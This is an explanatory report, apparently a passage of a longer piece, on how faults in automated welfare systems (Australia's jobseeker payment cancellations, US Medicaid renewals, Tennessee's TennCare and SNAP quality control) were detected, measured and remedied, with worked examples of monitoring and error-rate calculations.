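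The fault affected 964 people, whose payments DEWR cancelled 985 times between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, or about 36 times a month. A chart of cancellations would not have revealed the fault, because the system was doing what it had done before the law changed. Once officials had a choice, they should have spared at least some people, so staff could have checked for a lack of change by tracking the share of eligible people who kept their payments. If that share was still zero after several months, either every case deserved the harshest penalty or nobody was making the choice. An agency could list the indicators it expects to move each time the law changes, and investigate those that stay flat.

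Nobody noticed the fault until September 2023, when outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter pointed it out. DEWR then took almost ten months to stop the cancellations, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. If the monthly number of cancellations was steady, about 350 of the 985 came after the lawyers' warning.

IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that DEWR's quality checks missed the fault. Such checks can make the same error as the system if they rely on the same outdated rules.

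DEWR staff briefed the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office about the problem only on 27 November 2024, nearly five months after the cancellations stopped, according to the Ombudsman's August 2025 report, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare organisations, raised its own concerns nine days after that briefing.

### The wrong dates

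DEWR found a second fault in September 2024 while changing the system. It concerned people whose payments had been suspended and who had four weeks to meet a "reconnection requirement", such as attending the appointment they had missed. If they did not, DEWR could cancel the payment. In December 2020 DEWR had begun giving people five more business days to resolve a problem before a suspension. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* traces the fault to that change. To fix it, DEWR had to make the software use the correct dates and send reconnection notices as intended.

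A cancellation less than four weeks after the notice, or with no notice, should never happen. A daily search for such cases could have found the problem in early 2021, provided the log recorded when the system actually sent each notice. If staff had relied on the deadline the software calculated, every case might have looked correct.

The second fault could have affected many more people than the first. DEWR made more than 80,000 of these cancellations in the year before it stopped them, according to the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026). Not all were necessarily wrong, since some people would have missed the correct deadline as well.

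The often-quoted total of 1,009 people includes only a small part of this group. It combines the 964 people from the first fault with 45 others whose payments the system cancelled under the reconnection rule. The Brotherhood of St. Laurence's *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings* (2025) says that these 45 lost their payments even after a pause was in place. An agency that switches off an automated action should therefore keep counting how often it happens and investigate any count above zero.

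### The 2025 assurance review

DEWR hired the consulting firm Deloitte to compare the system with policy and business rules. The review ran from December 2024 to June 2025, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). ACOSS's *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report* says Deloitte could not give an assurance that the framework reliably operated within the law. Deloitte traced some problems back to 2018 and found that the system applied suspensions and penalties automatically without enough safeguards. IDM adds that Deloitte called the system "increasingly unstable".

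The first published version of Deloitte's review cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from the Amato case. Deloitte had used a generative AI model for part of the work. In an October 2025 letter, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that it had not followed appropriate review procedures. DEWR published a corrected report that month and corrected it again in February 2026. Deloitte's findings about the software may still be right, but the invented references are a good reason to rely more on the faults that DEWR and the Ombudsman confirmed separately.

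### What DEWR paused and what has restarted

DEWR stopped five types of decision within a year. The dates below come from DEWR. The status as of late October 2026 comes from DEWR's *Assuring integrity Targeted Compliance Framework* and the August 2026 statement described below.

| Decision | Paused | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling payments for persistent failures | 4 July 2024 | Still paused |
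| Cancelling payments for not reconnecting within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | Restarted 26 October 2026 |
| Cancelling payments, with a period of no payment, for "unemployment failures" | 5 March 2025 | Still paused |
| Reducing payments for persistent failures | 6 March 2025 | Still paused |
| Suspending or cancelling payments for refusing work | 5 July 2025 | Suspensions restarted 26 October 2026; cancellations still paused |

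In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, made the October restart conditional on system tests and other checks. He expected the remaining decisions to resume in the first quarter of 2027, once DEWR had put safeguards in place. The government has promised that people will be involved in key parts of these decisions and will use discretion where the law requires it. People were already involved in the cases affected by the 2022 fault, which is a reason to check that officials actually use this discretion.

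Welfare and legal groups that advise DEWR on the framework opposed the restart. They said DEWR had not answered some of their questions and might not have enough staff to handle extra calls. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that they feared people could be left without money for food or rent.

Ordinary suspensions continued during the pauses. The Antipoverty Centre's *Vague and incoherent* reports that providers issued 504,000 suspension notices from April to June 2025 and 618,000 from July to September, a rise of 23 per cent. Dividing the notices by the number of appointments and other requirements due in each quarter would show whether notices rose only because people had more requirements to meet.

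### Compensation for lost payments

DEWR first reviewed the existing records of the 964 people affected by the first fault. It compensated people if the original decision had ignored relevant information in those records, and asked the others for more information, such as whether they had been ill, homeless or experiencing violence. By 2 October 2025 it had paid more than A$870,000 to over 600 people, or about A$1,450 each. They made up at least 62 per cent of the group, so the missing discretion clearly had practical consequences.

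The Ombudsman criticised this process in a second report in December 2025. The Antipoverty Centre says the Ombudsman found the process neither fair nor reasonable and objected to the "vague and incoherent" information that DEWR gave people.

People affected by the date fault have to claim compensation. DEWR is using its data to find those most likely to qualify and began sending invitations in batches in October 2026. Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026) reports that the government has invited more than 50,000 people. DEWR has not confirmed that number on its compensation pages, and an invitation does not guarantee a payment. Anyone whose payment DEWR cancelled under the reconnection rule between 7 December 2020 and 31 December 2025 may be eligible. This period ends 15 months after DEWR paused the decisions.

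The 2022 law that gave officials discretion also required DEWR to set out safeguards for its use of technology. DEWR had not done so when the Ombudsman investigated. The department consulted the public on a draft, the Digital Protections Framework, in September 2026, more than four years after the law passed.

### The new tribunal's duty to report systemic issues

In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the tribunal that had heard the Robodebt appeals. Under the Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024, one of the president's functions is to inform the relevant ministers and the Administrative Review Council about systemic issues in agencies' decisions that the Tribunal identifies through its cases. This reporting route did not exist in 2017. The Act also re-established the Council, which had been inactive for years and which monitors the federal system of administrative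 law.

The Act also makes important rulings harder to overlook. The president can send a case that raises a significant issue to a guidance and appeals panel, whose decisions other members must take into account. The Tribunal must publish the panel's decisions and any others with significant legal or policy implications. If several members rejected the same debt calculation today, the president could report the pattern even if the agency quietly accepted each loss.

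The minister would still have to act on the report, and the Tribunal would need to recognise the pattern among many cases. If 5 per cent of the 964 people affected by the first jobseeker fault had appealed, the Tribunal would have received fewer than two of their cases a month, possibly heard by different members. The president also can't report a fault that nobody brings to the Tribunal. Outside lawyers found one of the jobseeker faults by chance, and DEWR found the other while changing its software.

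## United States: Medicaid renewals and the error found across many states

The US monitored its Medicaid programme deliberately in 2023, whereas Australia's jobseeker faults were discovered by accident. Congress required every state to report monthly on renewals, and in August the federal government announced that software in some states was ending people's health coverage even though the states had data proving those people qualified.

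States run Medicaid under federal rules, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) oversees them. The related Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) covers children in families that earn somewhat too much for Medicaid. States normally check each person's eligibility once a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Congress gave them extra money on condition that they kept people enrolled. The Government Accountability Office's (GAO's) *Medicaid* (2024) reports that the number of people on Medicaid grew from about 63.8 million in February 2020 to 86.2 million three years later. The condition expired on 31 March 2023, and states began checking everyone again, a process officials called "unwinding".

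### Automatic renewal and the household fault

A state must first try to renew a person's coverage automatically (an "ex parte" renewal), using reliable data it already has or can obtain, such as wage records. If the data are sufficient, the state renews the coverage and tells the person, who doesn't have to sign anything. Otherwise it sends a form asking for the missing information. Children, parents and most other working-age adults get at least 30 days to reply. If no form arrives, the state gives at least 10 days' notice before ending the coverage. Officials call this a procedural termination, because the state has not found the person ineligible. For the next 90 days, people in these groups can return the form and have the state reconsider without a new application.

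The state must run the data check separately for each person, because members of one family can have different income limits. CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), the letter that announced the fault, puts the limit for most adults at or below 133 per cent of the federal poverty level in most states. The median limit for children is 255 per cent.

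In an invented example, Rosa and her six-year-old daughter Mia live in a state where the Medicaid income limit is 133 per cent of the federal poverty level for adults and 210 per cent for children. Rosa got a better job in 2022, which raised the household's income to 180 per cent, but the pandemic rule kept her enrolled. In May 2023 the state found the new income in its wage records.

| Step | Software checks each person | Software checks the household as a unit |
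|---|---|---|
| Data check | Mia qualifies; Rosa appears not to | The household fails because Rosa does |
| Form | Asks only for information about Rosa | Asks for information about both |
| No reply | Rosa loses coverage | Rosa and Mia lose coverage |

Rosa has little reason to return the form if she knows she earns too much to qualify, and she may not realise that Mia's coverage depends on it. In the records, Mia's termination will look like any other for a missing form.

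The error could also harm adults. If a husband and wife both qualified on income but the state needed immigration papers from him, his failure to send them could end her coverage too.

### What the monthly reports contained

From April 2023 to June 2024, states had to report monthly figures on renewals, call centres, and people's moves into CHIP or subsidised private insurance. CMS grouped the renewal figures by the month the renewals were due, so that older cases did not obscure recent ones.

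The figures reached the public late. The American Hospital Association (2023) reported the first release on 31 July, for 18 states that had begun unwinding in April. Those states had renewed 46 per cent of the people due and terminated 32 per cent. The other 22 per cent were still pending, so the final share of terminations could have been between 32 and 54 per cent. The delay was no shorter a year later, as the latest renewal figures available at the start of July 2024 were from February.

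The required figures also did not separate children from adults. On the day of the announcement, Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Reveals States Are Incorrectly Processing Ex Parte Renewals* (2023) called for states to report by eligibility group, or at least separately for children and adults. It suggested two warning signs: children losing coverage for procedural reasons as often as adults, and children making up about the same share of terminations as of enrolment. Children have higher income limits, so states should be able to renew more of them automatically.

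Suppose a state has 100,000 renewals due in a month, half of them for children. With correct software, it terminates 20 per cent of the adults and 8 per cent of the children for missing forms, or 14 per cent overall. If the fault raises the children's rate to 20 per cent, the overall rate also rises to 20 per cent. Neither overall rate would attract much attention, because states differed so widely. GAO's *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance* (2025) found that fewer than 20 per cent of people lost coverage in six states and more than 40 per cent did in twelve. But children's share of procedural terminations would rise from 29 to 50 per cent, matching their share of renewals. Real figures would be less tidy, because the fault can't affect a child who is the only enrolled member of the household.

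Comparing children with adults also does not require reliable data from an earlier period. Georgetown's researchers thought the fault had probably been causing wrongful terminations for a decade, so a state's pre-pandemic figures might already have included them. During the pandemic there were too few terminations to provide a baseline.

However, the comparison can't identify the cause. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023) says Texas was barely renewing anyone automatically. Children and adults there would both have depended on returning forms, so their rates could have been similar even without the household fault. Texas told CMS that its automatic renewals treated each person separately, which may have been true of the few it carried out.

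### How the fault came to light

In March 2023, before unwinding began, CMS checked whether states were following the renewal rules. *State Compliance with Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements by December 31, 2026* (Tsai, 2024), a bulletin from CMS's Medicaid director, reports that the check found 35 states breaking at least one rule. CMS did not identify the household fault until the summer.

Many state officials could not have reported the error because they did not know their systems had it. GAO found that some states wrongly believed their systems complied. Illinois officials said they had not understood the federal guidance to require a separate check for each person, so the state had programmed its software to check households. The state's own tests would probably have missed the error because they would have been based on the same reading of the guidance.

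In early August, CMS sent each state a letter about that state's May figures. *CMS Sends Letters to States on Medicaid Renewal Data* (Kozminski, 2023) says CMS reviewed call centres, procedural terminations and the time taken to process applications. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CMS's parent department, says the data from 37 states suggested possible problems. A high rate of procedural terminations was a reason to ask questions, but none of the three measures pointed specifically to a problem involving households.

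CMS wrote to the states about the household fault on 30 August. In its published response to the 2024 audit, HHS credits a "multi-pronged data monitoring strategy" with the discovery. HHS describes that strategy as including the monthly reports and information from advocates, health care providers and others. In the letter, CMS describes its work with individual states and then says only that it had "learned of" the problem. Georgetown's researchers credit CMS's monitoring and an investigation that found the fault in several states. None of these accounts identifies the first clue, so it could have been an odd figure, a complaint or an answer from a state official.

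After finding the fault in some states, CMS ordered all states to test their renewal software and report within two weeks. CMS learned from their reports how widespread the fault was, which it could not have learned from the monthly totals.

GAO is more specific about who found other errors from the same period. Outside groups alerted CMS to terminations in Texas, and CMS found that system errors had removed about 100,000 eligible people. The system had ended coverage for some of them without processing the forms they returned. Outside groups also raised concerns about Arkansas, which was failing to check whether some people qualified on other grounds. In Ohio, the state's data showed a growing number of appeals still unresolved after 90 days, and officials traced most of the problem to one county. An agency could have missed the Texas errors if it relied only on reported totals, and would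 probably have noticed the Ohio delays later if it relied only on complaints.

### Pauses, restored coverage and slower software repairs

The August letter required states with the fault to stop procedural terminations for anyone it could affect. These states also had to restore coverage from the date it ended, without asking for new proof of eligibility for the gap, and tell people how to get unpaid medical bills covered. If a state could not quickly work out which members of a household had wrongly lost coverage, it had to restore everyone's. This meant insuring some people who no longer qualified, but eligible children did not have to wait while staff sorted through the cases.

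States also needed a safeguard until they had corrected the software. They could assign staff to check every household that had not replied, suspend renewals, or extend affected people's coverage for up to 12 months. A state that did not comply risked losing its extra pandemic funding and paying penalties.

CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) announced on 21 September that 30 states, counting the District of Columbia, had the error and that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. The later GAO report counted 29 states. About 420,000 people lost coverage in 28 of them, and the other state corrected the error before anyone lost coverage.

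The September figures were preliminary. CMS's *Preliminary Overview of State Assessments* (2023) lists five states that had not yet produced an estimate. Nevada and Pennsylvania each reported more than 100,000 people, but Pennsylvania counted at the household level, so its figure may include relatives whose coverage ended correctly. GAO's total is better to use, although it also depends on what states told CMS. Maine had the same fault but reported that nobody was affected, because it had already paused all procedural terminations over earlier problems.

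By late August states had removed about 5 million people from Medicaid, according to an Associated Press tally in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023). The household fault would account for roughly 8 per cent of these removals if most of the 420,000 it caused had happened by then. In half of the affected states it caused fewer than 5,000 removals, which would have been hard to see in a state total.

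| Action | Progress | Time since the August letter |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the affected states | First national count on 21 September 2023 | 3 weeks |
| Restoring coverage | Complete by January 2024 | No more than 5 months |
| Correcting the software | Some states still using temporary measures in April 2024 | At least 7 months |

CMS required 15 of the states to pause procedural terminations while they dealt with the fault. The temporary measures in April 2024 included having staff do the individual checks by hand. A child who lost coverage in May 2023 and was among the last to regain it could have gone about eight months without insurance. Restoring coverage retroactively would pay for treatment the child had received, but would not make up for appointments the family had cancelled because it could not afford them.

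CMS later told states to keep reporting some renewal and appeal figures after June 2024. It also began auditing terminations, starting with infants and children in ten states. GAO recommended that CMS document the oversight methods it had learned and put them into practice, and HHS agreed. In September 2024, CMS gave states until the end of that year to assess their compliance with all the renewal rules, and until 31 December 2026 to comply fully.

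### What a high procedural rate can mean

By the end of unwinding, states had removed 27 million people, about a third of those whose eligibility they checked. GAO found that 70 per cent of the terminations were procedural, according to a summary by ANCOR (2025), an association of disability service providers. A procedural termination is not necessarily wrong, since someone who has found a job with health insurance may ignore the form.

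Mail sent to old addresses can also be responsible. Many people had moved during the three years without normal renewals, and 37 states got permission to update addresses from postal records without first contacting the person. Staffing was another problem. Officials in one state told GAO that their monthly caseload was twice its pre-pandemic level, and some states relied on staff who had never processed a renewal.

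A state can separate these causes if it keeps more than the termination code. Returned envelopes point to bad addresses. A form that arrived before the termination but nobody processed points to a backlog or the fault in Texas, and there should be no such terminations. For the remaining cases, staff can check a random sample to see whether the people still qualified.

To detect the household fault, staff would need to search for people whose coverage the state ended over a missing form even though its own data showed they were eligible. That number should also be zero. But software that checks only households may never record a result for each member. Staff would then have to rerun the old data against the individual limits, or test the software with invented households whose correct results they already know.

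A dashboard needs to track people who stay enrolled in error as well as terminations. A defect in California's system kept about 175,000 people enrolled after they should have lost coverage, which would have looked like an improvement on a dashboard that tracked only terminations.

### Tennessee: a ruling after five years

Tennessee was among the states that told CMS in September 2023 that they renewed each person individually. Two months later, the state's Medicaid programme, TennCare, went on trial over other faults in its eligibility software, which had launched in March 2019. Grusin and Edwards (2024), lawyers for the people who sued, say in *Case Explainer* that Deloitte operated the software.

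On 26 August 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee ruled that programming errors and design defects caused TennCare to overlook some categories under which people could qualify, even when it had the necessary information (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2024). Some of these categories were for people with disabilities, so the failure also violated disability law.

One category in TennCare's rules shows how such a mistake can happen. It covers some people who became disabled before age 22 and lost a federal disability benefit because they began receiving Social Security through a parent. The state must ignore that Social Security income when it decides whether they qualify for Medicaid. If the software misses a person's benefit history, it will count the income and may find them over the limit. The termination would then look like a finding of ineligibility, so a dashboard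 that tracked only terminations for missing paperwork would not include it.

TennCare's notices made the error harder to challenge. They misleadingly stated that TennCare had considered every basis for eligibility, cited a 95-page set of regulations to support terminations, and left out the 90-day period for reconsideration. TennCare also had a policy of refusing hearings to people it decided had not raised a "valid factual dispute". The court held that this policy unlawfully denied people hearings. The policy would also have kept their cases out of the appeal figures.

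The court had certified 15 issues for the class action. It decided ten at least partly in the enrollees' favour and held that they had not proved their case on the other five.

Public radio station WKMS (2024) quotes the judge's finding that TennCare "sat on its hands for months before it fixed system-wide errors" that had cost disabled people their coverage. By the time the judge ruled, more than five years after the software's launch, TennCare had corrected some faults. The ruling settled only whether the state had broken the law. Fierce Healthcare's *TennCare violated healthcare rights of Tennessee Medicaid beneficiaries, judge rules* reports that the two sides were to enter mediation before any decision on an injunction.

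Federal officials got coverage restored within five months of their letter, while the Tennessee case took far longer. This comparison somewhat overstates the officials' performance, because they were dealing with one well-defined fault and could threaten to withdraw money. They had also missed that fault for years. The Tennessee case exposed problems with notices and hearing rules that a monthly count of terminations would not have covered.

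### Work requirements

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a 2025 federal law, requires states to start applying Medicaid work requirements by 1 January 2027. Many adults will have to show 80 hours a month of work, study or community service, unless they are exempt. States must use available data to check this where they can before asking people for proof. A person could lose coverage because she did not work enough, the data missed her job, or she was exempt but did not know she had to prove it.

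The law also makes many of the same adults renew every six months. If 10 per cent of people lose coverage for procedural reasons at each renewal, the share who lose it over a year rises from 10 to 19 per cent. States should therefore track the number of people who lose coverage over a year as well as the rate at each renewal.

The renewal and appeal figures that CMS told states to keep reporting in 2024 were not designed to show whether someone had worked. A state needs to count how many people it verified from data, how many it asked for proof, how many did not reply, and how many it found had not met the requirement. It should also break down terminations by the exemption that might have applied, such as illness or caring for a child.

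A new requirement has no earlier baseline, so a state can estimate beforehand how many people should lose coverage and investigate if the actual number is much higher. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set home-care hours, found that the state had made no such projection of the cuts. He told Axios, in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked.

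Arkansas introduced a work requirement for Medicaid in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost coverage within months. A federal judge stopped the requirement in March 2019. The total does not separate people who had not worked from those who had worked but not reported it.

Some states are adding AI to this process, including chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone they are exempt, they may not send proof, and the decision log will record only a missing form. To find the error, a state would have to keep the chatbot's answers and compare them with later terminations.

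Amanda Renteria, head of the government technology non-profit Code for America, advises states to try AI systems in small counties first and watch for sharp falls in eligibility. Comparing those counties with similar ones still using the old process would help to distinguish a software fault from the effect of the new law. States have little time left for such trials. The deadline CMS set in 2024 for correcting their existing renewal faults falls one day before the work requirements must begin.

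## United States: food assistance and the monthly random sample

In Medicaid, federal officials learned how widespread the household fault was only after they ordered every state to test its software. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, has a standing check called quality control. Every month, each state picks households at random and recalculates what they should have received.

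### How states draw and check the sample

Each state draws a sample of "active" cases and a sample of "negative" cases, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 275.10 Scope and purpose* requires. Active cases are households that received benefits that month. Negative cases are households whose application the state denied, or whose benefits it suspended or ended.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 275.11 Sampling* sets the sample sizes. A state that pays at least 60,000 households must review at least 2,400 active cases a year, or 1,020 if it promises not to challenge its error rate over the sample's size. A state with at least 5,000 negative cases a month reviews 800 of them a year, or 680 with the same promise. Staff normally draw a twelfth of each sample every month, so the smaller active sample comes to 85 cases a month. To draw 85 cases from a list of 510,000 households, staff can pick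 a random starting point among the first 6,000 and then take every 6,000th household. They may not swap a difficult household for an easier one.

A state reviewer then gathers evidence beyond the case file. The Oklahoma Department of Human Services' *Quality control* (2018) mentions household interviews, verification and "collateral contacts" (other people who can confirm a fact, such as a landlord who knows the rent). The reviewer uses this evidence to calculate the correct benefit and compares it with the amount the state authorised.

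The Better Government Lab's *QC Data Workshop* (2026) explains that a difference does not count as a payment error if it is within the tolerance, which was $58 for fiscal year 2026. If the facts for the sample month give a larger difference, the reviewer repeats the comparison using the household's circumstances when the state approved the benefits. The case is a payment error only if the second difference is also above $58, and the reviewer usually records the lower of the two. The second comparison can clear a case that was right when the state approved it, for example if the household later had a pay rise that it did not have to report.

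State staff review their own agency's decisions, so federal staff check some of those reviews. In large states they re-examine about 400 of the active cases and 160 of the negative ones, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 275.3 Federal monitoring*. For active cases, they may phone the household or investigate in person. For negative cases, they check whether the file has enough documents to justify the state's finding, so they could miss a wrong denial that is well documented. A state that disagrees with the federal finding on a case has 20 days to ask for an arbitrator who took no part in the federal check.

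### How the payment error rate is calculated

The payment error rate is the total of all overpayments and underpayments, divided by the benefits issued. Underpayments add to the rate instead of offsetting overpayments.

| Household | Received | Should have received | Error counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 | $200 | $100 |
| B | $150 | $250 | $100 |
| C | $240 | $200 | $0 (within the $58 tolerance) |
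| The other 82 | $19,310 | $19,310 | $0 |

The state paid A and B $450 in total, which is what the two households should have received together. But the errors add up to $200, so the payment error rate is $200 divided by $20,000, or 1 per cent.

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026), which oversees the programme, reported a national error rate of 10.62 per cent for fiscal year 2025, or $10.1 billion in payments that were too high or too low. The rate does not measure fraud. *SNAP Quality Control* (Buhrig, 2023) gives typical causes of error, such as a caseworker miscalculating a household's expenses or a recipient not knowing that she must report a small change in her hourly wage.

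Changes in the counting rules can also affect the rate. In 2022, reviewers began counting a household's whole benefit as an overpayment after certain procedural errors, even if the household was eligible and the amount was right. CBPP's *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System* says this contributed to higher rates that year. An agency that uses earlier years as a baseline must account for the change.

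### What the sample can find, and what it misses

People rarely challenge a mistake in their favour, as with Social Security's wrongly granted claims, and a household that receives $100 too little may not know the rule well enough to notice. A random sample includes both kinds of error. It can also reveal a fault that has existed since a programme began, because reviewers compare each case with the rules instead of with an earlier period. If the state has misread a rule, its reviewers may repeat the mistake, but federal reviewers have to apply federal law and regulations.

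USDA published the official 2025 rates on 24 June 2026, almost 21 months after that fiscal year began. The state can look at its own findings sooner, but one month's sample is too small to show much. If 15 per cent of cases normally contain an error, a sample of 85 will have about 13 such cases. Under the three-standard-deviation limit, staff would get an alert only if they found at least 23 such cases, so the error rate would have to nearly double before they could expect an alert.

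The sample can miss a rare fault for a whole year. In a state with 510,000 households, a fault that affects one household in a thousand produces 510 wrong payments, and there is a 36 per cent chance that none of them is among the 1,020 sampled cases. If the state has 100 offices of equal size, each office has about ten cases in the sample a year, too few to tell a good office from a bad one.

### Predicting which cases contain errors

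Some states now use the sample to train models that predict which other cases are likely to be wrong, so that staff can check them before payment. In March 2026, nearly 40 research and data staff from 15 states compared methods at a workshop organised by the Better Government Lab, a university research group, and its partners. The workshop summary records what participants said they had found useful but includes no measured results.

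Participants often used separate models for agency errors and client errors, because the remedies differ. If a caseworker failed to enter a change the household reported, the agency may need to alter its procedures or training. If the household left out a second job, the agency may need a clearer interview question. With a single model, staff might see both cases flagged without knowing which remedy to try.

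Most participants also preferred precision to recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that contain an error, and recall is the share of all errors that the model flags. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 cases contain errors, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each flagged case.

| | Cautious model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 500 | 4,000 |
| Real errors among them | 300 | 800 |
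| Precision | 60% | 20% |
| Recall | 30% | 80% |
| Review time | 42 hours | 333 hours |
| Errors found per hour | 7.2 | 2.4 |

The cautious model makes better use of scarce staff and bothers fewer households whose benefits are correct. But it misses 700 errors, which may have something in common, such as a type of income the model handles badly. An agency that uses such a model still needs the random sample to find out what the model misses.

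A state may have only about 1,000 reviewed cases a year to train a model on, so staff knowledge of the work matters a lot. Some participants improved their predictions by adding caseworkers' accounts of how errors had happened. Others added case notes, requests for information, or records of the tasks a case required. The number of screens a caseworker had to open helped predict agency errors. It may also contribute to them, in which case the agency could redesign the screens instead of continually checking the same kind of case.

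Participants disagreed about whether staff experience predicts errors. One state found it among the best predictors, with experienced workers making fewer errors. Another found no clear effect but noticed that junior staff got simpler tasks.

One state's model flags housing costs or insurance premiums that are round numbers, because they may be guesses. Caseworkers look up a case in a separate program to see its flags, but they do not have to act on them. Staff there should record whether anyone reviewed each flagged case. Otherwise, they won't be able to tell whether the model is bad or people are ignoring it.

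Most participants had not yet begun to correct their models for unfairness between groups. The quality control sample is a fairly safe starting point because it is close to random. If a state later adds results from checks on flagged cases, it will have more data about the kinds of household it already suspects, and the model may rate them as riskier partly because of that extra data.

### From an error pattern to a new screen

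Washington, DC moved more directly from finding errors to fixing them. USDA fined the District $4.4 million in 2023 for its high error rate. Code for America's *Shoulder to Shoulder* describes more than 60 sessions in which the organisation's staff sat with caseworkers and watched them process cases, and the caseworkers repeatedly mentioned addresses.

The District's case management system stores addresses in several places, and they must all match. If a client moves and enters the new address online, the system updates it for her but not for the rest of her household. Some caseworkers spent an hour on a single case, tracking addresses on paper. Staff also often made mistakes about whom to include in a household, which changes the benefit amount.

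Code for America built a browser extension that runs beside the case system, and had a prototype in less than a month. The extension warns caseworkers about missing, duplicate or mismatched addresses and possible mistakes in who belongs to the household, and the caseworkers decide what to change.

Seven caseworkers and four supervisors tried the extension for four weeks. Processing time fell by around 13 per cent, and caseworkers reported in weekly surveys that the extension helped them get the decision right the first time. Nobody has published a measured change in errors, and a pilot of this size would have been unlikely to detect one. The District would have to re-examine about 900 cases handled with the extension and 900 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 15 per cent in the share of cases with errors.

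The extension also doesn't fix the online form, which still creates the mismatched addresses that caseworkers have to correct. The District and Code for America were working to build the improvements into the system permanently. In the meantime, staff could count mismatched addresses across the whole caseload every day, which would show much sooner than the yearly error rate whether a repair had worked.

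### What the 2025 law charges states for errors

States had long faced penalties for high error rates, but the federal government paid for the benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, most states with an error rate of 6 per cent or more must pay part of the cost of benefits from 1 October 2027, the start of fiscal year 2028.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
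| Below 6% | None |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

Grocery Dive reports that a state can choose its 2025 or 2026 rate for the first year. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, counts ten states below 6 per cent and 36 that may have to pay in 2028. Another seven had rates above 13.33 per cent and get a delay. A state at 13 per cent could therefore start paying in 2027, before one at 14 per cent. CBPP argues in *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* that this penalises the states with better accuracy.

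The bands make very small differences in error rates expensive. Michigan's rate was 9.89 per cent in 2025, only 0.11 points below the threshold for the higher band. *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026) puts the state's possible cost at $300 million. If that is a 10 per cent share, the 15 per cent share would be $450 million. Michigan could use its 2025 rate to stay in the lower band in the first year, but not afterwards.

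A difference that small can easily be luck. If a state's average benefit is $350 and exactly 15 per cent of households have an error of $140, its true rate is 6 per cent. With a sample of 1,020 cases, the measured rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5.1 to 6.9 per cent, and the range would be wider if the errors varied in size. Nebraska's rate for 2025 was 5.9 per cent, according to *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025* (Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services, 2026). Its staff may well have done good work, but that result does not show that the true rate was under 6 per cent. States that chose the smaller sample have also given up the right to blame chance when their own measured rate is just above 6 per cent.

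With so much money at stake, a state also has a stronger motive to overlook errors in its own sample. The federal re-check is the main safeguard. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System* (2023) proposed reforms covering federal access to state computer systems and changes to sampling.

### Wrongful denials do not count towards the bill

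The payment error rate covers only households that received benefits. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, notes that the rate omits eligible people whose applications the state rejected or whose benefits it wrongly stopped. Those mistakes go into a separate measure, the case and procedural error rate (CAPER), which does not affect a state's share of benefit costs.

A state can therefore lower its bill by wrongly denying people benefits. Suppose it pays 1,000 eligible households $300 each, and the payments to 100 of them, mostly people with irregular wages, are each wrong by $210. The payment error rate is $21,000 divided by $300,000, or 7 per cent. The state then demands more payslips, and 50 of those 100 households lose their benefits because they cannot supply them in time. The rate falls to $10,500 divided by $285,000, or 3.7 per cent. The state now owes nothing, and a dashboard that tracked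 only payment errors would show a success even though 50 eligible households had lost their food assistance.

This can happen without any official intending it. A manager who asks for more proof in difficult cases may only want accurate payments, and some requests for proof prevent errors. But the manager will see payment errors fall and may never learn about the families who gave up.

CAPER is a weak counterweight even for a state that watches it. The Food and Nutrition Service explains in *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2024) that reviewers count a case as an error if the state acted late or sent a faulty notice, so the rate mixes wrong denials with correct ones that staff handled badly. In fiscal year 2024, the national rate was 43.81 per cent and Georgia's was 82.30 per cent (Food and Nutrition Service, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*). These figures do not show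 the share of people wrongly refused. An agency needs to separate the two kinds of error before it puts the rate on a dashboard.

A state can also do better than the national average on one measure and worse on the other. In 2024 Michigan's payment error rate was 9.53 per cent, below the national average of 10.9 per cent, but its CAPER was 49.83 per cent, above the national average.

Neither sample covers households whose case closed because their certification period, the time for which the state had approved them, ran out. These cases are no longer active, and they do not count as negative ones. A household can lose benefits this way because its renewal letter went to an old address. To estimate how many of these households still qualified, states would need to draw their own random sample of expired cases and check each household's eligibility.

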